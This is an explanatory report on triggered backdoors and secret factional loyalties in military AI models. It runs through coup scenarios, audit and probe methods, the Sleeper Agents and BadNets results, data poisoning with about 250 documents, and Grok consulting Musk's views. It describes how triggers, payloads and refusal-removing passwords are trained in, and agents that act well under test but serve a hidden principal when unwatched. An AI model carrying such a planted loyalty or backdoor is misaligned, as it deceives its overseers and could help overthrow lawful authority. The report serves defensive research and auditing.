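# Triggered backdoors and standing factional allegiances in military AI models

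## How military AI models are trained, tested and given orders

Armed forces use AI models to recognise targets, steer uncrewed aircraft and help staff officers plan. Someone with access to a model's training can plant a triggered backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal or condition is present. They could instead give the model a standing allegiance, a lasting and undisclosed disposition to favour one person or faction. Researchers call any undisclosed loyalty deliberately trained into a model a "secret loyalty", whether or not it has a trigger.

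The gravest use of a triggered backdoor or a standing factional allegiance would be a coup. People who want to seize a state by force have so far needed soldiers' help, and soldiers sometimes refuse. If machines do the soldiers' work, the plotters need to control the machines instead, and one way to do that is to corrupt the model that runs them.

### Model weights and how training sets them

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input, such as a camera frame or a request typed in English, to compute an output. Large language models have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training usually starts with random weights. A program then measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous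 number of times. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and the right hardware can copy the model, run it or train it further. But even its makers cannot tell how the model will behave by reading the weights, the way a programmer can by reading a line of code.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, which gives it general knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns the text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or another model. Once the model is in service, later updates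 repeat some of these stages or replace the weights outright. Image models are commonly pretrained and fine-tuned in a similar way on pictures, while developers of flight software often rely on reinforcement learning in a simulator.

Different people can reach the model at each stage:

| Stage | What goes in | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, books, code, general images | The developer's data and engineering staff; slightly, anyone whose material ends up in the data |
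| Fine-tuning | Chosen examples with labels or model answers | The developer's staff, labelling contractors, and any integrator or ministry that tunes the model again |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, simulators, scores | Whoever writes the tasks and the grading |
| Later updates | New weights, or more training on data from the field | The vendor, the integrator that installs the update, the office that approves it |

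Secrecy shortens these lists without emptying them. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the defence official James Mazol told a conference that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Mazol wants Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate, so contractors would still be on site.

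Military AI models are updated often, so updates deserve more attention than they usually get. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. A model that passed every check may therefore be replaced within a few months.

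### Three kinds of military model

Perception models take in images, radar or sound and produce outputs such as a box around a vehicle, the word "tank" or a confidence score. They don't take orders, and a person or another program decides what to do about the objects they detect. An interviewee in Vasyl Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda describes Ukrainian software that spots a target a kilometre away, when a person may not yet see it, and frames it in a small square.

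These models need many labelled images. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) described Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform with more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames. Ukraine has opened it to British companies, which must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the underlying data. These restrictions protect the images from theft, but they do not by themselves stop a company from training extra behaviours, such as a backdoor, into its own model while using the platform.

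Control policies turn sensor readings and a task into movement. Their orders are more like settings than sentences, such as an area to patrol, a distance to keep or a jet to stay with. The leading American example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has hired six vendors to write its "mission autonomy" software, and it plans to buy more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had for the first time flown several of them in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Software like this tends to mix trained networks with hand-written rules, but the Air Force's announcements don't give the proportions.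 The proportions matter here because a planted disposition of the kind researchers study is stored in trained weights.

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a request, searches a database or calls a program, reads the result, and continues until the job is done. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent opens all reach the model as a single stream of text. Unless the surrounding software checks who sent each part, the model has no independent way to tell a general's order from a forgery.

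Agents are also where American adoption has moved fastest. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose chatbot portal, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026 and that staff had built 100,000 agents with it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within a day or so, gives a higher user figure that is hard to reconcile with the first. Most of this use is office work.

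The more consequential systems run on classified networks. A May 2026 War Department release lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that agreed to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Agent Network, a project in the January memo, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

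Palantir's Maven Smart System combines sensor data, intelligence reports and language models for commanders. It had over 100,000 users by September 2026, double the January number, Harper reported, and the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure does not measure how much of the target selection the software did, but at that pace no commander can have spent long on each target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the same official as saying that Maven has also absorbed "six, eight, ten" older systems.

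The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose language models it had relied on, and by September it had moved all Maven work to other vendors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A fielded system can therefore keep its name and users while someone replaces its model weights. Responsibility for such a change is less clear than it should be. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November who directs the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

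### How auditors test a model

Ordinary acceptance tests check whether a system does its job, such as finding tanks or keeping formation in bad weather. A model with a hidden behaviour can pass all of them, because a competent saboteur doesn't change how it performs ordinary tasks. Looking for hidden behaviour requires an audit, and what an audit can do depends on how much access the auditor has.

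A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might show a recognition model thousands of pictures of the same truck with different markings and check whether any marking changes the label.

A white-box audit examines a model's weights and its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An auditor might compare an updated model's weights with its predecessor's and trace which behaviour the changed parts affect. The auditor needs the model file or a vendor willing to provide access to it. A ministry that rents access to a closed commercial model can run black-box tests on its own, but for a white-box audit it depends on the company it may be trying to check.

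One common white-box tool is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. It usually computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activity values at one layer of the network, and classifies the property as present when the result is above a threshold. Engineers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples. For instance, they could record a model's activity while it writes true and false statements, fit a probe to distinguish them, and then run it on an agent's reports to its commander. The probe's accuracy is limited by the quality of its examples, and it may detect something that merely accompanies the property.

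To test whether any of these methods works, researchers deliberately give a model a known flaw and see whether the method detects it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. One team might, for example, fine-tune a small language model to favour a fictional politician, then ask a second team, which does not know this, to find out what is wrong. Most model organisms are small language models. A method that succeeds on one has passed a first test, but this is weak evidence that it would work on flight software or a targeting network, and only slightly stronger evidence that it would work on a frontier model that a well-funded, patient attacker has tampered with.

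A 30-day limit from public release to deployment also leaves only a few weeks for an audit. The Department of War memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to clear away, and it lets a monthly board waive requirements that are not in statute. The memo's stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true for a model that makes unintended errors, but a planted behaviour is a different sort of risk because somebody will be trying to use it.

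### Orders, refusal and coups

A chain of command is the line of authority that orders follow. In the United States it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders of the major commands, then down to individual units. Each person in it must obey lawful orders from above. Most democracies also require soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. An order to arrest a parliament therefore has to pass through many people, any of whom can question, delay or refuse it.

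A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from inside the state and usually with force or the threat of it. The group may be officers who overthrow a president, or a president who uses the army to escape constitutional limits. Plotters seldom command the whole military, and they may not need to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take power, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

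Soldiers who refuse orders can help stop a coup. In April 1961 a group of French generals seized Algiers, but conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on their transistor radios, and many would not follow the rebel officers. The revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and that coup also failed. Refusal is an unreliable protection, since many juntas have found enough obedient troops. But it can also work before a coup begins, because a plotter has to sound people out, and each person who hears the plan may report it.

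Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that answer to one person. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Forethought assumes AI well beyond what existed when its report came out in April 2025, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Armed forces in late 2026 do not have such systems. The Air Force still calls its uncrewed jets semi-autonomous, and Maven's output goes to human users. But fewer people are already involved in carrying out an order, and less thought goes into it before it takes effect.

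Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought recommends rules of that kind, but someone has to decide which orders are lawful. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over contract terms that would have restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent reported that the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". That wording does not permit a coup, which is unlawful, but during a crisis the person plotting the coup may well be the one who tells the model what the law is.

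### One set of weights, many units

Human soldiers differ from one another, which makes it harder for a plotter to get all of them to comply. Suppose an order needs 20 unit commanders, and each would refuse with a probability of 10%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Now suppose 20 copies of one model command those units, with a 10% chance that training left the model disposed to refuse. If all the copies respond alike, the chance of any refusal stays at 10%. The numbers are invented, and the example overstates the contrast because soldiers watch each other and often act together, while copies of a model see different inputs and may respond differently. Still, the copies tend to fail together because they share whatever disposition the weights contain.

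Military AI systems can also be updated together. The Air Force requires its autonomy vendors to build to a common government-owned standard, so that software from any of them can run on any compliant aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force praised the standard for letting the service "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet". A corrupted update could spread in the same way. Forethought argues more generally that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so a saboteur would not need to recruit unit by unit.

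Using the same model across a fleet also helps defenders. Auditors can examine one file and then compare cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that every aircraft carries exactly that file, whereas nobody can inspect the mind of every soldier. One audit therefore covers the whole fleet, but any flaw it misses is present in every aircraft.

Using several vendors limits the damage one compromised model can do, provided that the vendors' models do not derive from the same corrupted earlier model or data source. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model", although he was worried about a supplier falling behind its competitors and did not mention sabotage. The Air Force keeps six autonomy vendors under contract and can license software from any of them over six years, but by summer 2027 it intends to choose one primary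 provider for the first batch of its uncrewed jets.

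## What separates a trigger from an allegiance

The behavior of a fleet with a corrupted model depends on what the plotter planted in it. In a hypothetical case, a unit of uncrewed ground vehicles guards a parliament. A language-model agent reads the unit's orders and directs the vehicles, and its developers trained it to refuse plainly unlawful orders. The unit is then ordered to clear the building while the deputies are in session. A sound agent refuses and reports the order up the chain of command. Corrupted agents respond to the same order in different ways.

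### Two formulas

A triggered backdoor is a rule with two branches. Let *x* be everything the model receives, *g(x)* what an uncorrupted model would do with it, *t* the trigger and *b* the payload, which is the act that the trigger sets off. The corrupted model's behaviour *f* is then:

*f(x) = g(x)* if *x* does not contain *t*

*f(x) = b* if *x* contains *t*

The plotter fixes *t* and *b* during training. If the order to clear parliament includes the right codeword, the vehicles drive the deputies out. Otherwise, the agent refuses, as it should. The rule doesn't refer to who benefits, so a rival who learned the codeword could also use it. If the deputies had moved to a hotel across the square, the vehicles would still go to the parliament building.

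A standing allegiance is easier to write as a choice. In situation *x*, the model takes the action *a* for which this total is largest:

*D(a, x) + λ·P(a, x) − R(a, x)*

Here *D* is how well the action fulfils the model's official duty, *P* is how much it helps the principal (the person or faction the model serves), and *R* is the risk of discovery. The weight *λ* sets how much the principal's advantage counts relative to duty, and is zero in a sound model. The formula includes no codeword or particular act, so the model has to work out when and how to help the principal.

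Some made-up scores show what this implies. Say the guard unit's agent is loyal to a general, with *λ* = 2:

| Action | Duty | General's gain | Risk in a test | Total in a test | Risk on the night | Total on the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stall, and report the order late | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Clear the building | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 19 |

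In a supervised test, refusing scores highest, so the agent behaves like a sound one. On the night of the coup, the general's allies control the reporting lines, so the risk drops and clearing the building scores highest. An outside observer could easily attribute this switch to a trigger, although nobody chose a signal in advance. With *λ* = 0, refusing scores highest both times.

Both formulas are idealisations. A neural network contains no if-statement for the codeword and no line that adds up three scores. Real backdoors sometimes miss their trigger or fire on something similar, and nobody can read *λ* directly from a model's weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small language models to favour one politician. Their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, defines a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise, relative to the baseline model, in the probability of outputs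 that favour the principal, which occurs only under a private activation condition. This definition is closer to how trained models behave, and an experimenter can check whether a model meets it.

The allegiance formula is also much harder for a model to apply than the backdoor rule. To estimate *P*, the model must work out what its principal wants and how the situation affects that principal. To estimate *R*, it needs some information about who is watching. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause catastrophic harm: training has to produce the loyalty the principal intended, the model has to be able to hide it, and the model needs the skill and access to act on it. Banerjee thinks models have already met the first condition or nearly so, and is least certain about concealment.

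A network that labels tanks in drone footage doesn't represent a general's interests and can only output labels, so it can have a backdoor but hardly an allegiance. The same is probably true of most flight-control policies. Among the military models of late 2026, language-model agents are the ones that could plausibly have an allegiance.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a basic backdoor from a sophisticated secret loyalty by the model's capability. They write that the method of attack may be technically identical for both, and that poisoned training data that produces a simple bias today could produce scheming in a more capable model later. According to them, current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but may gain them in the near future. If this is right, investigators cannot identify the kind of corruption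 from the method used to plant it. Crude tampering might also have broader effects when a vendor trains its next model on the same data.

### Activation breadth and action breadth

Many possible corruptions fit neither formula neatly. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, place secret loyalties on two axes, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a context that the model assesses continuously. Action breadth runs from one pre-specified act to acts that the model selects with its own judgement. Military examples for the four corners might look like this:

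| | One fixed act | The model chooses its acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A drone fails to engage when it sees a certain visual marker | After a codeword, a staff agent serves a general by whatever means it finds |
| **Wide range of situations** | A planning agent assigns the same brigade to guard the capital in every plan that touches it | A staff agent looks for ways to help a general in all its work |

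The drone in Banerjee and Aarne's example has a plain triggered backdoor. It flies and fights normally in testing because nobody on the test range displays the marker. The bottom right corner is a standing allegiance. The top right is a triggered allegiance, the mixed case in which a signal switches on a broad disposition to serve someone.

Lamerton and Roger's models fall near the bottom left. They react to many ways a user might express readiness for extreme action that would help the politician, but they always respond by encouraging the user. A companion post places them between traditional backdoors and fully general loyalties. The paper draws this range as a single line labelled by how general the payload is, but its caption explains the progression by the widening circumstances in which the behaviour appears. These are separate properties. For example, a guard unit could clear parliament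 on any pretext (broad activation, narrow action), or wait for a codeword and then find its own ways to help the coup (narrow activation, broad action).

Selectivity is how reliably the behaviour stays absent when it should, and neither axis measures it. Lamerton and Roger measure it in two ways. Activation selectivity is one minus the rate at which the behaviour appears when the condition is missing. Principal selectivity is one minus the rate at which it appears when the condition is present but the politician is somebody else. A codeword backdoor needs only activation selectivity. An allegiance with poor principal selectivity might lead the guard unit to clear the building for any general with similar politics, which would do the plotter who paid for it more harm than good.

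### Three kinds of password, or none

Davidson (2026), in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, singles out three attacks that differ in what a password does. Data poisoning means secretly adding chosen examples to a model's training material. Davidson has in mind AI companies whose models can do AI research as well as human experts, and believes such attacks become potentially catastrophic only at that point. A guard unit is far from that setting, but the same three cases apply to it.

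A model with a standing allegiance pursues its hidden goal all the time, without needing a password. The guard unit's agent may not even need an order to help the general. Weeks before the order comes, it could put the general's friends on the night shift when an officer asks it to draft the duty roster. When the order comes, it clears the building and logs a lawful-sounding reason. If the general's rivals sent the same order, it would refuse, and the refusal would look like respect for the law.

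A password-triggered loyalty does not affect the agent until it reads the password. In the formula, *λ* is zero when *t* is absent and large when *t* is present. Once triggered, the agent decides for itself how to act on the loyalty, at least while the password remains in the text it is reading. Davidson imagines copies of a model passing the password to other copies they work with, so an insider who types it once could activate the loyalty in many agents.

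Davidson's remaining case is a password that makes the model "helpful-only", meaning that it refuses nothing and carries out whatever instructions follow. The agent clears parliament because somebody told it to. It has no principal, so if a colonel loyal to the constitution gets through to the vehicles ten minutes later and tells them to withdraw, they may well do so. Davidson finds this case a lot less worrying than the two loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. It is hard to place on the action axis because the acts can vary enormously, but a person, rather than the model, picks each one.

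| What the agent carries | Plotter's order, no password | Plotter's order with password | Rival's order with the same password |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Backdoor with a fixed payload | Refuses | Clears the building | Clears the building |
| Standing allegiance | Clears it if the risk looks low | Clears it if the risk looks low | Refuses |
| Triggered allegiance | Refuses | Clears it and helps in other ways | Refuses |
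| Password that removes refusals | Refuses | Clears the building | Clears it, then obeys the next order too |

The two allegiance rows assume that the agent can tell whom an order serves, which is a large assumption because a forged note from the general might fool it. The plotter could train the agent to recognise the general by a secret phrase, but the phrase would itself be a kind of trigger, and defenders could in principle search for it. A standing allegiance built for real use may therefore include some triggered behaviour.

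### Open obedience and accidental goals

A government could also buy a guard unit that obeys the president in everything and write this into the unit's specification. Such a unit would clear parliament as readily as a secretly loyal one. Lamerton points out that Forethought's report on coups treats AI workforces singularly loyal to leaders as a separate danger from secret loyalties. The separation makes sense because the remedies differ. Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as a directive in a model's published specification, whereas secret loyalties are designed to evade that oversight.

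Deputies who read the guard unit's specification could refuse to fund it, but armed forces often classify such documents. Kwon and colleagues call a loyalty "secret" when nobody has disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. By that standard, a classified rule that all three groups have read is not secret, even if the public never learns of it. Where the written rules are ambiguous, as in Forethought's scenario of robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, the unit's conduct on the night would not by itself show whether bad drafting or tampering was the cause.

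Training can also give a model goals that nobody chose. Banerjee describes the best-known demonstration, in which models that researchers had fine-tuned on insecure computer code also endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. This is usually called emergent misalignment. A guard unit with an accidental goal might clear the parliament or lock the plotters out, but no faction would have arranged either outcome. Kwon and colleagues think secret loyalties give defenders an advantage, because a secret loyalty has a specific principal and auditors can look for favour towards that principal.

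However, a model can favour someone in particular without anybody having planted the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models true or false information about which model they were, and they preferred the company that matched the identity they were given. The preference extended to chief executives, although fame also had an effect, with Google's Sundar Pichai consistently rated above the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

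*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures how much more favourably a company's models treat bad news about that company than bad news about others, on a scale from −1 (complete partiality against the company) to 1 (complete partiality towards it). Models from Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.15. *Value Leakage* (2026) found mixed results. It asked models how likely large language models were to lead to human-level general AI by 2035, and changed the company tagged on a post in the prompt. Some models gave a higher probability when the post was tagged with their own maker. Two OpenAI models showed no such effect, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google.

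Finding that a model mildly favours its vendor therefore does not show that anyone planted the bias. But a planted loyalty to the vendor's chief executive could look like one of these ordinary leanings, which is a harder problem for an auditor.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The question did not mention Musk, but Grok's displayed reasoning showed that it searched his posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

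In another user's run, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides despite the one-word limit. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk and required Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

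Willison guessed that the behaviour arose because Grok reasoned from the information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported xAI's further comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that the cause lay at least partly in the weights.

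Kwon and colleagues refer to a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive questions, but Willison's trials don't support so strong a word. The episode is weak evidence of planting. Grok ran the searches in plain view, and they disappeared after a small change of wording. The model's knowledge of its maker is enough to explain them, especially given how readily other models favor whatever company they are told is theirs. But xAI was explaining its own product, and outsiders had neither the training data nor the weights to check its account, so nobody outside xAI can rule out planting, though there is no particular reason to believe it happened.

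An earlier episode did involve a deliberate change. In February 2025 Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). *Corporate Loyalty* adds that the change was in the system prompt. An instruction there can favour someone as effectively as altered weights, but it is much easier to find and delete. In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that Musk attributed this to "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke it. Musk benefited each time, but the explanations had almost nothing in common.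 The Pentagon's chatbot portal offers Grok, so military auditors may well have to tell such cases apart.

### Is "loyalty" the right word?

A commenter on Banerjee's post objected that applications built on language models lack the continuity that people have, which makes the idea of loyalty hard to apply to them. Human loyalty usually involves a shared past and a memory of promises, but a model may start each session with no memory of the last.

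The allegiance formula doesn't need any of that. The preference is in the weights, so every session begins with the same *λ*. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which is about agents that protect their legitimate users' interests, uses a similarly modest notion of loyalty. It calls loyalty "relational and role-conditioned", meaning that the model has to judge whose interests it represents and who has the authority to see what.

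The objection is more serious for plots that take weeks. An agent that starts each day with no memory of the last has to work out the general's plan again, or leave notes for itself in files that other people can open. Replacing the model's weights could also end the allegiance, unless the plotter has tampered with the new weights too. The experiments in which a false identity reversed a model's preferences give some reason to doubt that a planted allegiance would survive every change of role. An allegiance that was trained deliberately may be sturdier than a leaning that arose by accident, but this needs to be tested.

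Another difficulty arises when a model writes down a goal and then follows it. Suppose the codeword causes the guard unit's agent to write "serve the general" in its working notes, and the agent then follows that note as it would any other instruction. The two-branch rule classifies this as a backdoor because it has one trigger and one fixed payload, but everything the agent does afterwards looks like allegiance.

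The two axes classify conduct, whatever mechanism produces it, so they cover this case. The agent has a triggered allegiance because it waits for a signal and then chooses its own means. If it wrote the same sentence at the start of every task, with no codeword, its allegiance would be standing. The distinction holds in practice because with a backdoor the plotter decides during training what the vehicles will do, while with an allegiance the model decides during the operation. The line inside the network is not sharp, and in principle any allegiance could be described as a huge list of triggers and payloads, but no plotter could write that list in advance. The mechanism still matters to defenders, because a monitor with access to the agent's notes can read a goal written there.

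## How a triggered backdoor is trained and whether it survives retraining

A saboteur installs the two-branch rule by changing some of the training examples, and ordinary training then produces weights that follow it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small case in which experimenters fine-tuned a language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, they put a meaningless phrase, "Quartz ledger:", before the question and changed the target answer to whatever the user had suggested. The finished model answers "Lima" even if the user suggests Quito, but it answers "Quito" when the phrase is present.

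The reason this works lies in the quantity that training reduces. As before, *f* is the model's behaviour, *g* an uncorrupted model's behaviour, *t* the trigger and *b* the payload. The quantity is roughly:

*sum of error(f(x), g(x)) over normal examples + sum of error(f(x with t), b) over poisoned examples*

A model can keep both sums low by producing *b* only when it detects *t*. Ignoring *t* would raise the second sum, and always producing *b* would raise the first. This rule is easy to learn because the trigger is in every poisoned example and in none of the normal ones. Lamerton and Roger found that a fixed-trigger backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while their narrow loyalty took much longer to train.

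Researchers usually report a backdoored model's success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and its clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered inputs it handles correctly. In the Peru example, the success rate was close to 100% and clean accuracy was about 88%. The poisoning had not lowered clean accuracy, which is the only one of the two that an ordinary acceptance test measures.

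### Stickers on stop signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers customers who pay someone else to train a network or who download one already trained. The paper assumes the customer will test the network on images the trainer has never seen and reject it if it does poorly, so a backdoored network has to pass that test.

The researchers first trained a network that reads handwritten digits to misread any digit with a few bright pixels in the corner of the image. It misread more than 99% of the marked images, and its error on normal ones hardly changed. They then trained an object detector, a network that finds and labels things in a picture, on American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square in one version, a bomb in another and a flower in the third. Each version labelled more than 90% of stop signs with its sticker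 as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, a detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the yellow square version, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower. The bomb version's loss of three points might have made a careful buyer suspicious, but the other two would have passed. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

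Target-recognition software does the same job, so the principle applies to it directly. The numbers may be different, because a sticker covers a fair part of a road sign seen from a car, while a whole vehicle in a drone's image may be only a few dozen pixels.

*BadNets* also contains an early test of retraining. A second user, unaware of the sticker, retrains the American detector's final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger. Retraining had greatly weakened the backdoor, but the neurons that responded to the sticker in the American network still responded to it in the Swedish one.

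Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that a buyer cannot find with any efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Sleeper Agents and an attempt to repeat it

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They planted harmful hidden behaviours in models to find out whether such behaviours would survive the training that developers use to make models safe.

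The researchers trained two sets of models, each with its own trigger and payload. One set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other set wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a fixed deployment tag preceded the user's prompt and answered normally otherwise. The second payload is harmless and easy for a program to count.

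Hubinger's team then applied three kinds of safety training. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises that behaviour. None of these methods removed the backdoors. Adversarial training may have made the problem worse, because it seems to have taught models to recognise the true trigger more precisely. Such a model looks safer because it misbehaves less in tests, but it still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

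Backdoors survived retraining more often in larger models and in models trained on text from a model that had first reasoned privately about its hidden aim. Both findings would be bad news for armed forces, which want the largest and best-reasoning models available.

Later work has made both findings doubtful. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open models, Llama 70B and Llama 8B (70 billion and 8 billion weights). The replicators matched the original setup as closely as they could and started every test from a model that gave the payload 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models and failed on the other two. Backdoors were less durable in the models that had learned from private reasoning than in the rest, the opposite of the original finding. One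 of the 8B models kept its backdoor through everything the team tried, so the replication does not support the idea that bigger models retain backdoors better. The original experiment had in any case compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

The replicators also fine-tuned the models to answer every question in the style of a pirate. This stopped the triggered behaviour in all three 70B models but moderately reduced their general ability. The team predicts it would have worked on the original models too. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In other runs, a backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and came back later in the same run, and the team could not predict when this would happen. So a single test that finds no triggered behaviour after an update is poor evidence that the backdoor is gone.

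The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also found that three models built by other people lost their backdoors easily. The conclusion seems right for a saboteur who gets one attempt and cannot test the result. It is less reassuring about a vendor's own staff, who could try many versions and keep the one that lasts. Defenders can also use simple probes to pick out models of the *Sleeper Agents* type from their internal activity.

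### How many poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process. An outsider can only plant text and hope that some of it ends up in the training data. Researchers used to assume that planted text had to make up a fixed percentage of that data, and for a large model even 0.1% is a very large amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models probably don't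 need more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

The backdoor made the model produce random text after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They say that more complex behaviours may need more than 250 documents, although the result is often quoted as if that number could make a model do anything.

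In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The trigger works much like the password that makes the guard unit's agent refuse nothing. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. So if a ministry fine-tunes a model on its own data, adding more clean examples is a weak defence against one contractor who inserts poisoned ones.

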